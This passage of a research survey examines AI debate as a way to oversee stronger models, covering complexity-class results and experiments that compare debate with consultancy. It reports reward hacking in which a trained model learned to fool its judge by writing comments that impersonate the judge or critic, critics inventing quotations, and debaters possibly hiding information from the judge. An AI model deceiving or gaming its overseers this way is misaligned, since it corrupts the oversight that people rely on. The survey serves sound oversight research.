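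The paper on prover-estimator debate starts from problems where both yes-answers and no-answers have proofs that a program can check in a given time, with queries to human judgement. With polynomial time, this class is the intersection of NP and coNP, relative to the human oracle. Within it, the guarantee of a useful answer applies only when the model can find a stable argument and answer all of its subclaims. The paper doesn't claim that the method reaches a whole complexity class, so the method has no place in Hubinger's ranking.

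### Refusing fragile arguments

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too fragile, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that subclaim. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

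To find the probabilities, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This minimum sum, called the fractional block sensitivity, equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. If he picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever Alice's conclusion is false.

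For example, suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and a majority decides. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least about a 26% chance of finding a misdescribed paper by picking one of the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 support it, a single error could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding that error falls to 1 in 50. He can then reject the argument as too fragile.

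With *d* levels, Bob catches a false answer in at least one of every $\rho^d$ debates on average. If every claim rests on 99 subclaims, of which 66 are supposed to be true, a three-level argument has 970,299 pieces, but Bob catches a false answer at least once in about 59 debates. For Alice's 1,024 claims, ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels, so Bob catches her once in 1,024 debates, as often as he would by guessing.

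Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. To be 99% sure about an argument like Alice's, Bob and the judge must together check at least 1,004 of its 1,024 claims, if each needs a separate human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this limit because Bob examines every claim before the judge asks about one.

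The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question separately. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds on average over many questions. Li and colleagues expect the stronger guarantees to make training easier and more stable.

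### From larger classes to affordable honesty

The later debate theorems rank lower by complexity class than the 2018 theorem, which covers all of PSPACE. They cover only problems in or near NP, but they allow honest debaters to run in polynomial time, and people answer far fewer questions than they would if they checked the whole argument.

Doubly-efficient debate also allows for human judges who disagree at random, but leaves open what happens when the typical human answer is wrong. Stability protects against occasional mistakes, since 16 wrong verdicts can't overturn a majority of 66 in 99, but not against a prejudice that affects most of the 66. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in their choice of subclaims.

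*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) uses such theorems in a larger argument that an AI system is safe to use. The argument needs four claims: the system has become good at debate, good debaters are mostly honest, the system stays honest once in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly support the second claim. Holland and colleagues point out that even honest debaters may reveal information they shouldn't, so this claim doesn't rule out every kind of harm. The fourth claim matters because an average guarantee allows some wrong answers. A system that is 95% accurate across thousands of harmless tasks and a few dangerous ones could still fail on all the dangerous ones.

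Prover-estimator debate also gave up an attractive feature of the 2018 proposal, which let a debater raise considerations that the opponent left out. In the holiday debate, Bob could bring up the passport that Alice hadn't mentioned, but as an estimator he can only give probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda for complexity theory asks whether counterarguments and cross-examination can be restored without bringing back obfuscated arguments.

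## Experiments that compare methods from different classes

To test whether a method from a larger class works better in practice, researchers would need to keep the judge and the models the same, choose questions from a known class, and allow as many rounds as the theory assumes. Debate reaches PSPACE only if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, but experiments usually fix it at two or three. Three rounds of halving narrow a dispute over the primes below 1,024 to 128 numbers, which a judge could test one by one, but they narrow a dispute over the primes below $2^{1000}$ only to $2^{997}$ numbers, which is far too many to test.

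The table matches common experimental conditions to the classes they would reach with perfect play and a perfect polynomial-time judge.

| What the judge gets | Closest class |
|---|---|
| Only the question | P |
| One model's answer and argument | NP |
| One model's replies to the judge's questions | PSPACE, if the judge tosses coins and can ask enough questions |
| An answer and one criticism | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ |
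| An answer, a criticism and a rebuttal | $\Sigma_3\mathrm{P}$ |
| A debate whose length grows with the question | PSPACE |

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can often question the model. An experiment that compares consultancy with debate may therefore not be comparing NP with PSPACE.

### Recognising a digit from six pixels

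Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in their 2018 paper on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its bright pixels, chosen at random. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

In the debates, two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing one bright pixel to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They couldn't misreport a pixel, but they could choose pixels that helped their case. The player whose digit the judge rated as more likely won. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar got credit for an image if any of the nine false digits could win.

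These results depended on making the liar name a digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Many of the remaining errors came from the rule that players could reveal only bright pixels. A 5 could pass for an 8, for example, because the honest player couldn't reveal a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

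Irving and colleagues used a search program to choose each move instead of training the players. The program tried thousands of continuations and used the judge to score them. The experiment therefore shows what strong play can do with one particular judge. It doesn't compare debate with a single persuader, because the baseline used random pixels rather than pixels chosen by one player. The images are also all the same size, so the experiment can't show how either method performs on larger questions.

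### One persuader or two debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline. Judges answered questions about a short story that they could read only through the debaters' quotations. They did better with debate than with consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Consultancy showed the opposite trend. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

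In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explained that the AI judge in this work believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right only half the time if a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, but would be right 74% of the time if the consultant chose its own answer and chose correctly 80% of the time. The size of debate's advantage therefore depends heavily on how the experimenters set up the baseline.

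In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael addressed the problem of gullible judges by training a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy. They also trained the debaters. Debate was still the only method in which stronger models made the judge significantly more accurate. The gain was modest, about 4% according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

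In all these experiments, the judge lacks information that the debaters have. A judge who could read the whole story might find the answer without help. The experiments test whether debaters will reveal the relevant passages, whereas the complexity results concern a judge who can see the whole question but can't do the necessary computation.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the theory by adding mathematics, coding, logic and image questions, with a judge weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not significantly better than letting the judge answer alone.

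A perfect polynomial-time judge would reject every argument for a false answer, because a false answer has no valid proof. Making a consultant defend the wrong side would then do no harm. When debate beats this kind of consultancy, that is at least partly because real judges accept bad arguments, which the complexity classes don't take into account. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, consultants who argued for false claims about Covid and the climate sharply reduced GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge. Debate was more robust, though speaking order affected the verdicts.

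*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest comparison with human judges. Each of the 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The statements covered ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. In a debate, each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

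Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the change under debate was statistically significant. But the debate group started ten points lower, and the two groups finished nine points apart. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would be too small to rule out chance as the cause of the final gap. Combining judges' verdicts after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%. This sizeable improvement came from a change unrelated to the debate's complexity class.

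AI judges gave mixed results on the same topics. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79% after debate and from 84% to 77% after consultancy, though only the drop after consultancy was statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48% after debate. For these judges, the choice of model mattered more than the choice between consultancy and debate.

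### Adding a critic and a rebuttal

Two studies from 2026 varied the number of statements but kept the judge the same, which comes closer to testing the lower levels of the 2018 hierarchy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer, a second model agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which asks for the rule behind a few example grids.

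They scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score. The table shows how the score changed when they replaced consultancy with debate.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
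| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Elasky and colleagues hypothesise, from only five pairs of models, that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge did not meet the second condition. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it checked the answer itself 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% of the time under debate, where it tended to summarise the two sides' arguments.

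Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. When debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of the judge's verdicts unchanged. In preliminary runs, letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference either.

The tasks gave little reason to expect rebuttals to help, so this doesn't count against longer debates. A program must work on every input, so a critic can refute a faulty one by naming a single input on which it fails. If the judge can work out the right output for that input, the dispute is over. Many wrong puzzle answers can be refuted in a similar way, because the proposed rule doesn't fit one of the examples. Such questions have the $\exists x \, \forall y$ form and need only an answer and a criticism.

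In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model. The complexity results assume such training, but most experiments leave it out. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge scored it. In the debates, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution, and in some runs Alice could reply.

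Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training with an answer checker instead of the judge gave 77.3%. The critic made a bigger difference later in training. Without one, Alice learned to fool the judge and her accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak.

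Alice's rebuttal brought no further benefit in preliminary runs with the ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Three statements worked better than two with this judge, and two better than one. The weakened judge was nearly as accurate with three statements as the ordinary judge was with two.

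This is the same order as NP, $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ and $\Sigma_3\mathrm{P}$, but the classes don't explain it. The extra statements helped because the judge was bad at checking. A judge that made no mistakes could check a complete mathematical solution line by line, so it would need only one statement.

The debaters also behaved differently from those in the proofs. With the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. In early runs without a word limit on criticism, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left him less room to explain a subtle error.

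### Training several proof systems on the same tasks

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, made the most direct comparison between methods from different classes. They trained models as provers and verifiers under several protocols and listed each protocol's theoretical class.

| Protocol | How it works | Class |
|---|---|---|
| adp | One prover sends a single message | NP |
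| mac | Two provers compete, and the verifier asks no follow-up questions | MA |
| debate | Two provers compete over several rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | The verifier questions one prover over several rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | The verifier questions two provers who can't communicate | NEXP |

The first task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten points each were the same apart from their labels. The verifier was a small neural network that couldn't always tell by itself. It learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly with nip, but did no better than before with adp, debate or mnip.

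Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to a simple strategy in which the verifier picks a point in one graph and asks the prover for the corresponding point in the other. The verifier can't do this in adp because it can't ask questions, and they thought having two provers made the strategy harder to learn. The classes would not have predicted this result, since debate has the same class as nip and mnip has a larger one. The problem is in NP, because a list of matching points is a short proof that two graphs are the same.

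The second task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o served as the provers and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day repeatedly fine-tuned both models on runs in which the verifier had been right. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, about 11%, came from nip and mnip. The number of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts was lowest with mnip.

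These results fit the theoretical order better, since the protocol with the largest class did best on the hardest programs. But nip beat debate, even though both reach PSPACE. The verifiers in debate and in solo training had learned to reject too many programs, because the fine-tuning data included only their correct guesses. Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by replacing some of the guesses with the right answer early in training. The solo verifier then became much more accurate, and debate did particularly well at avoiding repeated failures.

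### Why none of these studies tests the ranking

None of these studies tested the methods' complexity classes, which would require giving the same methods increasingly long questions of one kind to see which failed first. Each study measured accuracy on a fixed set of questions, usually with a fixed number of rounds. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) likewise describes earlier debate experiments as comparing the judge's accuracy under debate with its accuracy under consultancy.

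The questions were also too easy to test what the larger class adds. Finding a passage in a story, checking a solution and finding an input that breaks a program don't require the long chains of claims and counterclaims that separate PSPACE from NP. Even if the larger class made no difference on these tasks, it might still matter on harder ones.

The PSPACE proof relies on narrowing a debate to a single disputed claim, but some debate formats leave out this step. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates that form one continuous conversation instead. This makes them less fragile, but some questions may become extremely resource-intensive or impossible to settle.

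There is even less evidence for the higher part of Hubinger's list. None of these studies lets a debater question saved copies of its opponent or compares debate with amplification, so they can't test how the list orders these methods. *From Competition to Coordination* describes earlier work on market making as mainly a toy implementation. Michael and colleagues expected debate and market making to give similar answers in practice, although Hubinger's list puts them in different classes.
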